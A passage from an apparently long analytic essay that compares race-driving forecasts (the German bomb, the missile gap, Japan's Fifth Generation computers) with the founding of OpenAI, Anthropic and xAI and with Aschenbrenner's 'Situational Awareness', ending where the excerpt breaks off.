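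By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb program was making no real progress, because it could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of industrial-scale work. Britain may have known sooner. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference abstract by Lustig, discusses a claim that the spy Paul Rosbaud reported Germany's decision in 1942, but the evidence for it is thin.

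In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but refused to treat this as final while any doubt remained. The next month Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June, Stimson was describing the race to some of the same people in the past tense. Goudsmit concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves did not accept this until the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists the following spring.

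Groves reasonably argued that failing to find a bomb project did not prove that none existed, and that the loss from being wrong would have been enormous. As in the stag hunt, when being left behind would do that much harm, even a small chance that the rival is racing is reason enough to race. But this reasoning can justify nearly anything, and Wellerstein observes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves.

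Work on the American bomb continued after it was clear that there was no race with Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once this was known. By then the likely target was Japan, which had no bomb to deter. Fear of Germany explains the start of the program and its acceleration in 1942 much better than the decision to continue in 1945.

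Physicists in several countries understood fission, so someone would probably have built an atomic bomb eventually even without the fear of a German one. It is much more doubtful that the United States would have done it by 1945. The American effort had started slowly, and the scientists who pushed to speed it up cited Germany. Without that fear, a country at war would have had little apparent reason to spend so heavily on an untested weapon that might not be ready in time. The project also led to a nuclear race with the Soviet Union, rather than the forecast one with Germany, by giving the Soviets something to match. They tested their own bomb in 1949.

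### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was the belief, widespread among Americans from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. It grew out of an earlier forecast about bombers. In July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range Bison bombers at a Moscow air show. Air Force Intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed and estimated future production from the size of the factory. By 1956 the official forecast was that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

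CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs of Bisons. They found planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between. The factory was evidently building planes in batches of five, and the Air Force had assumed ten. (The Soviets may also have flown the same planes past the attachés more than once.)

While the agencies were still arguing, the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November the official estimate projected 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow ran a crash program. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA historical collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan says there was no solid evidence for the estimate and that Air Force Intelligence had essentially replaced the word "bombers"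 with "ICBMs" and kept the number. Analysts still believed that Moscow wanted a force big enough to destroy America's, so when the bomber forecast failed, they applied the same belief to missiles.

An estimate that the agencies completed in February 1960 gave figures for launchers. Two CIA historians later compared them with the actual numbers.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
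|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Several people who promoted the idea of a missile gap had something to gain from it. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was missing many Soviet missile tests. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, and Symington hoped to become president. A committee investigated and found no support for Lanphier's claim. Symington and other Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, kept warning of a gap, and the most alarming figures in the press came from Air Force leaks. President Eisenhower doubted those figures but could not explain why without revealing his secret U-2 spy planes.

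The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also promoted the idea of a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Khrushchev was bluffing, and the historian Timothy Naftali used Soviet leadership records to explain why on a panel published as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumer goods, while betting on missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that the United States would exploit his weakness in the meantime, so he hid it. Such a bluff can work in a game of chicken, but the Americans responded by building more missiles.

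Satellites exposed the bluff. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Later missions showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported in spring 1961 that the ICBM force barely existed. The new *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 21, 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50. With better evidence, the intelligence agencies also forecast much more accurately. They expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

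The Soviet Union was building many missiles, but very few that could hit the United States. The same estimate put the number of its medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

### A thousand missiles without a gap

Soon after taking office in 1961, Kennedy doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM, and tripled the construction rate for submarines carrying Polaris missiles. His officials were already learning that the missile gap was false. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara*, Kennedy's defense secretary recalled that it took him about three weeks to find that the gap was in America's favor. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told WGBH that they reached this conclusion in February or March. Both men were speaking decades later, and the official estimate in June still assumed 50 to 100 Soviet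 launchers. The written record leaves little doubt that officials knew the gap was false by late September.

The plans hardly changed after the new estimate. Two days later, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles by mid-1967. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara gave exactly those numbers for the force in place. The main reason recorded in the memo was to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still strike back at both military targets and cities. McNamara also wrote that the United States would not let the Soviet Union seriously outnumber it in ICBMs. He did not claim that this was happening, and he calculated that even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast proved right, the two sides would be equal in mid-1964.

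Two causes other than the forecast certainly contributed to the American missile buildup. The first was Sputnik, together with the ICBM test that preceded it. Bird and Bird credit these real achievements with prompting new science programs, student aid and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programs. A Soviet satellite overhead could alarm Americans even if they did not believe the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. The second cause was Eisenhower's decision to make ICBM development a top priority in 1955, before either event.

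The other cause was rivalry between the armed services, which is clear from their purchase requests for 1963. The Air Force wanted 600 fixed Minuteman missiles and no Polaris missiles, while the Navy wanted 160 Polaris missiles and only 100 Minutemen. Together, the services' requests would have brought the force to 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by mid-1967, nearly twice McNamara's 1,887. McNamara also remembered the head of the Strategic Air Command asking for 10,000 Minutemen, which the Air Force's chief of staff had already cut to 3,000. Requests this large do not look like a response to any particular count of Soviet launchers. The services' intelligence estimates also fit their budget interests. The Army and Navy, which would lose money to Air Force missiles, produced the lowest estimates, which proved the most accurate.

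Still, the forecast mattered in at least two ways. It gave the services a public justification for their demands and made restraint politically risky for Kennedy, who had campaigned on closing the gap. According to Naftali, Kennedy later asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles when the Soviets had so few, and the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a Soviet program that would leave the United States behind four years later. The possibility of a future gap also influenced how many missiles the United States built. McNamara said he did not know what the Soviets intended to build, so he arrived at 1,000 by estimating what they could build in seven years. He said this gave the United States more than it needed.

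An internal memo supports his view that the build-up was excessive. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), budget director Kermit Gordon pointed out that, by McNamara's analysis, American forces could achieve "assured destruction" under expected conditions without any Minuteman missiles. A smaller American build-up would almost certainly have happened anyway, so the case for a self-fulfilling prediction depends on the extra missiles and how Moscow reacted to them.

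On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric announced in a speech that the United States was ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Gilpatric later said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow during the dispute over access to Berlin. Naftali says Khrushchev then told his colleagues that war was now possible and decided to put pressure on the United States around the world. In Naftali's view, this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* also links the crisis to the missile gap, arguing that belief in the gap had contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe, including 15 in Turkey.

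The larger Soviet build-up came afterwards. An American estimate published by the Office of the Historian gives 205 to 235 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1964. A declassified estimate on The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, gives 1,527 by October 1972. McNamara thought America's excess of nuclear weapons had stimulated this growth. He had chosen the American force himself, so his view is harder to dismiss as self-serving, but he offered no Soviet evidence for it.

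Much of the build-up would probably have happened anyway. The September 1961 estimate already predicted that Soviet leaders would want several hundred ICBMs, and Penkovskiy had warned that many would eventually come. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) also finds that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought an advantage. But that finding is also consistent with the forecast having enlarged the race, because a Soviet leadership unwilling to be inferior would have had fewer missiles to match if the United States had built 400 instead of 1,000. McNamara saw this in 1961, when he wrote that future Soviet numbers would be "influenced by our own decisions". The false forecast most likely made an existing race larger and more dangerous, though nobody can say how many missiles it added.

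### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear about its plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then increasingly dense chips. The new machines would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners hoped people could eventually talk to them, ask them for expert advice and have them translate.

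Work began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo under the engineer Kazuhiro Fuchi, with a ten-year schedule. Western accounts often gave a budget of $850 million, which included money expected from companies. The project spent a little over ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth and that Japan had a plan to dominate its production, while the United States had none. They warned that America would lose its lead in computing without a comparable national effort. Feigenbaum had helped found two companies that sold AI software, so he stood to gain from more AI spending. Many readers found the warning plausible because Japanese companies had recently taken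 most of the world market for the latest memory chips.

Western governments and companies responded with four large programs.

| Program | Who ran it | Money |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, from 1982 | A consortium of American computer and chip companies | Roughly $50–75 million a year |
| Alvey, from 1983 | British government with industry | £350 million, including about £200 million of public money |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, from 1983 | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | About $1 billion over ten years |
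| ESPRIT, from 1984 | European Community with industry | About 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner) in the first phase, half of it public |

The book could not have caused most of these efforts, because American companies had founded MCC, and a British committee had recommended what became the Alvey program, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published it. Japan's own announcement is a more likely cause. Britain set up the Alvey committee after its delegates returned from the Tokyo conference. But European officials and companies were discussing what became ESPRIT before the Japanese project began, and they worried about IBM as well as Japan.

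DARPA's motives were mixed. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes how Robert Kahn, who led the agency's computing office, wanted a larger program for his own technical reasons. The director, Robert Cooper, found the Japanese challenge useful for winning over Congress. Japan was partly a pretext, but it helped get the money approved. Fear of Japan also led Congress in 1984 to reduce the antitrust risks for companies that did research together, as MCC's members were doing.

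None of the programs produced the machines the forecast described. Fuchi's institute built working parallel computers, but cheap, general-purpose chips improved so fast that specialized logic machines had no market. In 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone. DARPA's money advanced computer vision, planning software and self-driving vehicles, though not general machine intelligence, and the initiative ended in 1993. Alvey wound down in the late 1980s, and in 1990 Japan's Fujitsu bought control of ICL, one of the British companies Alvey had supported. ESPRIT lasted until 1998 as a general technology program, and MCC's members decided to close it in 2000. American companies came to dominate personal computing, software and the internet, mostly with products none of these programs had planned.

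Feigenbaum and McCorduck overestimated how much Japan's project would achieve, but the project was real. The Western programs do not seem to have made Japan race harder, since its project spent less than foreigners expected and ended roughly on schedule. Without the scare over Japan, governments would probably still have funded computer research because of the competition over chips, but they would have been less likely to put so much into AI all at once.

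### Why only one forecast fed a two-sided race

A mistaken forecast helped bring about substantial spending in all three cases, but only the missile gap fed a lasting race between the forecaster's country and the predicted rival. Secrecy explains part of the difference. Germany did not know how much the Allies were spending, while the Soviet Union could easily see American missiles, which had to be visible to deter an attack. But Japan did not escalate even though its Western rivals' programs were public.

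The stakes were also higher in the missile race, where falling behind seemed to threaten a country's survival rather than some future sales of logic machines. The Soviet Union also had the means to catch up and a tested weapon to copy or improve. Japan's planners had no tested design to copy, and spending more on their approach made less sense as it lost to ordinary chips. A forecast is therefore more likely to produce a two-sided race when the rival can see the response, can match it and cannot tolerate being behind.

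Correcting the forecasts had limited effect. British intelligence gave Groves good reason to doubt the German bomb in 1943, and McNamara learned from satellite images in 1961 how few ICBMs the Soviets had. Both men then relied on what the rival might still be able to do, which was much harder to disprove. By then, each program also had its own laboratories, contractors and military uses. To prevent a race, a correction probably has to come before people depend on the program's funding.

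## AI laboratories founded to keep a rival from winning, 2015 to 2026

Governments acted on the forecasts about the German bomb, the missile gap and Japan's computers, but private founders were the first to act on the forecast of an AGI race, by starting companies. A lawsuit has since made public much of their correspondence, so we can compare their reasons with what their rivals were doing.

### Someone other than Google

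*OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a LessWrong compilation of messages from court filings and OpenAI's blog, begins with an email dated May 25, 2015. In it, Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, told Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later, Musk replied "Agree on all" to an email in which Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

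Altman's argument depended on two forecasts, that AI was inevitable and that Google would otherwise build it first. He could have campaigned for governments to stop AI if he had thought they were able to, and he would have had little reason to hurry if he had thought Google was far from success.

Musk distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page in particular. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, but The New York Times has described a similar argument between them that other guests heard at a party.

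Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped in November 2015 that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the discussion toward humanity winning rather than any one company. Musk replied the same evening that he wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

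OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015. That morning Altman emailed Musk that he had heard DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited. The next day, OpenAI responded to the rumor by raising each founding employee's salary by $100,000. The emails do not show whether DeepMind made the offers.

### What DeepMind and Google were already doing

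OpenAI's founders were right that DeepMind wanted to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started it with that aim in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* recounts. Google had also run a deep-learning group, Google Brain, since 2011, and Facebook had opened an AI laboratory in 2013, so the big companies were competing for researchers before OpenAI existed. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and later said he did so to keep an eye on AI.

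The founders were less reliable on timing. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He cited only its resources, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". General Groves had reasoned similarly about Germany. DeepMind was making real progress, and its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players the next month, but the company was still far from AGI in 2019.

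The worst of these fears had the least evidence behind it. Musk said DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, agreed that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Their published emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, and that Google refused. The report weakens the case against Hassabis, but it gives people who worried about Google little reason to worry less.

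### How a counterweight became a competitor

OpenAI's leaders kept comparing it with Google, and each comparison raised their estimate of how much money they needed. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, the main hardware for training AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla, sent Musk a count showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the strongest universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

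Karpathy also wrote that if OpenAI could not keep up but went on publishing its research, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and run it at a larger scale. He suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, whose car sales could fund it, rather than withdraw. Musk left the board that February, and in December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

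In March 2019 OpenAI, which had been founded to keep AGI out of one technology giant's hands, created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later, leaving OpenAI dependent on another technology giant.

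Musk later sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not resolve the question of the founders' motives. Evidence in the case showed that in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that a company formed to prevent an AGI dictatorship should not have a structure that let him become the dictator. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's plan for AGI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the idea that love of humanity drove any of this and says, "It's power." The founders' emails support a more complicated reading, in which they feared what a rival would do with AGI and trusted themselves, though not always each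 other, to do better.

### A Chinese project that nobody found

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders were also talking about a foreign rival. On July 21 Musk forwarded them a news article about China's new AI plan and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed completely, but a redaction hides the response he proposed.

At a meeting with US intelligence officials that same year, Altman said that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, drawing on a New Yorker investigation, reports that one official concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project. China did have an AI plan, but it set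 ambitious public goals for a whole industry, which is very different from a crash program to build AGI.

OpenAI's pitch to the officials seems to have failed, since the company turned to private investors for its billions. This suggests that alarming forecasts do not always persuade. The officials could check the claim against their own intelligence, so they did not need to trust the person who would receive the money.

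Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, also summarizing The New Yorker, describes another idea from that year, a "countries plan" in which Brockman proposed to enrich OpenAI by playing governments against each other. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* adds that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. It also quotes a denial, according to which the discussions were about how to encourage cooperation between nations.

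### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter meant to prevent the kind of race its own founding had encouraged. OpenAI worried that late AGI development could become "a competitive race" that left too little time to make the technology safe. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

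In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team cuts its precautions because the runner-up is close behind. If the runner-up has promised to drop out and help, the leader can keep its precautions. The promise would also reverse the usual effect of a race forecast, since news that a rival was near AGI would give OpenAI a reason to stop instead of speeding up.

But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is. The promise also excludes any rival that OpenAI distrusts, and its founders had distrusted DeepMind. OpenAI also commits in the charter to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", arguing that advocating for safety would not be enough. A company that has to lead to have influence will find it hard to admit that a rival should be the one to finish building AGI.

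OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, even though Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than Nobel laureates could arrive as early as 2026. OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when its board briefly removed Altman. Axios reports that the trial confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a merger at that time. The talks arose from the leadership crisis and did not result in a merger.

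The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, lists it in its *November update* among the commitments that carried over, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. However, Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, a new statement of the company's aims. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The campaign's *Sept. 2026 update* (Not For Private Gain, 2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to explain how it was preparing to carry it out. As Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, OpenAI disclosed that month that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and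 Google for several weeks, but none of the three had agreed to stand down.

### Anthropic's case for joining

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and launched Anthropic in 2021. They have said they left because of safety concerns. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, they were also fighting over power and credit.

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it expected AI to advance quickly whatever the company did. It argued that safety researchers would need access to the most capable models, because some dangers would appear only in those, and that building them takes a great deal of money. It also argued that a company at the frontier could influence how the industry and governments behave. Anthropic has since described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at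 the frontier than to leave it to others.

Altman had made nearly the same argument about Google in 2015. The argument is reasonable only if the newcomer's extra care outweighs the extra pressure it puts on everyone else, and the newcomer can control only its own care. Anthropic recognized this problem, and when it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, it kept the model for research instead of releasing it.

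Seetharaman and Wang's Reuters investigation, *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), as carried by Inside Retail, cites four people familiar with the matter. They say that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on November 30. The sources are anonymous, and ChatGPT must have been mostly finished already to be released so quickly. The rumor probably affected when OpenAI released a chatbot rather than whether it did. Still, this account is the most direct evidence in this case that belief about a competitor sped up a launch, and Anthropic was deliberately holding back at the time.

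According to TechCrunch, Anthropic told potential investors in 2023 that the companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Race predictions like this give investors a reason to fund faster development.

### xAI, the third option

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. In an interview in April he said he wanted to offer a "third option" besides Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. He complained that OpenAI was training its AI to be politically correct and that Page had never taken safety seriously enough. At xAI's launch in July he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well.

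Musk had helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and eight years later he started xAI as a counterweight to both. He may have believed his stated reasons, but he had also lost a struggle for control of OpenAI and watched it succeed without him. Either belief in the danger or jealousy would explain his founding xAI, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of forecasts than OpenAI is.

### "The race starts today"

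Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public, partly to protect its reputation. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to show more than 20 AI products that year and was looking for ways to speed up its safety reviews.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "The race starts today". He told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested it beforehand had urged the company not to launch it, and that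 one had called it "a pathological liar". In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to move faster.

The New York Times reported that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things they could fix later. He reasoned that the first company to introduce a product often wins in the long run just because it started first. This kind of forecast about the payoff from winning can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

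Ordinary commercial competition explains much of this episode. ChatGPT's audience was growing fast, so Google could see a threat to its search business without a forecast. Microsoft had little of the search market and told investors that each additional percentage point would be worth $2 billion in revenue. Nadella's talk of a race may have added some urgency at Google, but Google had declared its "code red" well before he spoke.

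### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The promise did not depend on other developers doing the same, but from October 2024 the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable protections.

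In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, and that stopping would not have helped anyone. In its published explanation, Anthropic similarly argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

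The behavior of competitors was Anthropic's main reason, but it also said that tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that no single company could achieve some of the strictest security measures. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Earlier that month, Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors who would have lost heavily from a pause. Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure.

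In stag hunt terms, Anthropic had concluded that the probability of its rivals racing was far above the tipping point. That was a fair description of the industry in 2026, and a pause by one laboratory might well have achieved little. But Anthropic's own success had helped make that description accurate, and withdrawing its promise gave other laboratories one less reason to expect anyone to hold back.

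### Would these companies have entered anyway?

More companies would have entered AI whatever anyone predicted, because costs were falling and the science was advancing. In 2017, Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Karpathy thought the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s, so progress came mainly from computing power and data. If so, anyone with enough money could compete. Google researchers also published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017 for anyone to use. Some people would have entered out of ambition too. One reader of the email archive comments that if Musk had not quarreled with Page, he would have found some other fault with his rivals, because people like him want to do the most important thing themselves.

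Profit explains Microsoft's investment well but OpenAI's founding poorly. The founders chose a nonprofit, and their recruits gave up money to join it. Brockman's notes from early 2016 mention that Facebook verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, when OpenAI was offering newcomers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. O'Brien (2026) observes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that by the time of the trial, Musk and Altman agreed that AI needed enormous sums of money. That need made OpenAI commercial, but it arose after the founders had decided to compete with Google.

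Meta and Google, by comparison, did not fear losing a race to AGI. They still did the research, but they were slower and more careful about products until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta had released its BlenderBot chatbot three months earlier, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the public found it boring "because it was made safe", according to *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI. Then came OpenAI's ChatGPT*. Google had a better chatbot but did not release it. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise traces a race-like dynamic to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic.

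It is hard to say how long this caution would have delayed a public release. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release their work. Their startup, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, someone would probably still have shown the public what these systems could do within a year or two, but there might not have been several laboratories already convinced that second place was worthless.

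## Situational Awareness and other essays that forecast a national race

The founders of OpenAI privately worked out most of their reasons for racing. In 2024, people from the leading laboratories began to publish essays arguing that the United States was in a race with China, or soon would be. Officials in Beijing could read these essays as easily as officials in Washington, so the essays, unlike Einstein's letter, could in principle alarm both sides.

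The best known of these essays is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series that Leopold Aschenbrenner posted in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* gives his explanation that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI saw this as a leak. He founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

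### From trend lines to superintelligence

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a forecast that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", based on extending two trends. The computing power used to train leading models was growing roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware, added a similar gain, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year.

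He estimated the effect of this growth from the progress it had already produced. He compared GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected another 100,000-fold increase over the four years after GPT-4, and therefore another jump of about the same size. (His two rates alone give 10,000-fold, so he was assuming somewhat faster growth than these rounded rates.) He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving a chatbot tools so that it can carry out long tasks as an agent.

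The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak point, and Aschenbrenner admits it is "difficult and flawed". General intelligence, unlike computing power, is not easy to measure or extrapolate. His better evidence is the poor record of cautious forecasters. On MATH, a test of competition problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in 2021 to 50 percent a year later and then to more than 90 percent. Professional forecasters had expected far less.

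The second forecast is an intelligence explosion. Once AI can do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Aschenbrenner expected this to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030. Progress might be slower if the automated researchers ran short of computing power for experiments.

The third forecast, in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, explains why winning the race would matter. Aschenbrenner predicts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won that ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks superintelligence could compress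 a century of military progress into less than a decade. The leading country might even destroy a rival's nuclear forces preemptively, by locating its submarines, sending in swarms of tiny drones and building much better missile defenses.

The Gulf War is a favorable example for Aschenbrenner's argument. The United States had an even greater technological advantage in Afghanistan and still withdrew in 2021, because it was never willing to commit everything it had. But governments would probably hold back less in a war for survival, which is the kind of war Aschenbrenner has in mind. In stag hunt terms, he was telling both governments that the gain from racing alone and the harm from being left behind were far greater than they had supposed.

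### A Chinese effort that he expected later

Aschenbrenner wrote in his introduction to the series that "the AGI race has begun," but the competitors he described in 2024 were mostly American companies. He rated the best Chinese models as equal to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he wrote that American companies had made a much bigger bet on AI than anyone in China.

Aschenbrenner forecast that the Chinese Communist Party would "take note" once it saw $10 trillion companies, trillion-dollar computing clusters and AI automating software engineering. He thought China could then catch up by building faster and by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. In ten years, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. Its best AI chips gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, but he thought a determined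 government could afford the extra cost.

He also wrote that he did "not know the intentions of the CCP", but that Americans should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. This is advice about planning under uncertainty, which is much easier to defend than a prediction about Beijing. Groves and McNamara had planned the same way, and such planning leads to the same spending whether or not the rival is racing.

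### Where the forecast turns into advice

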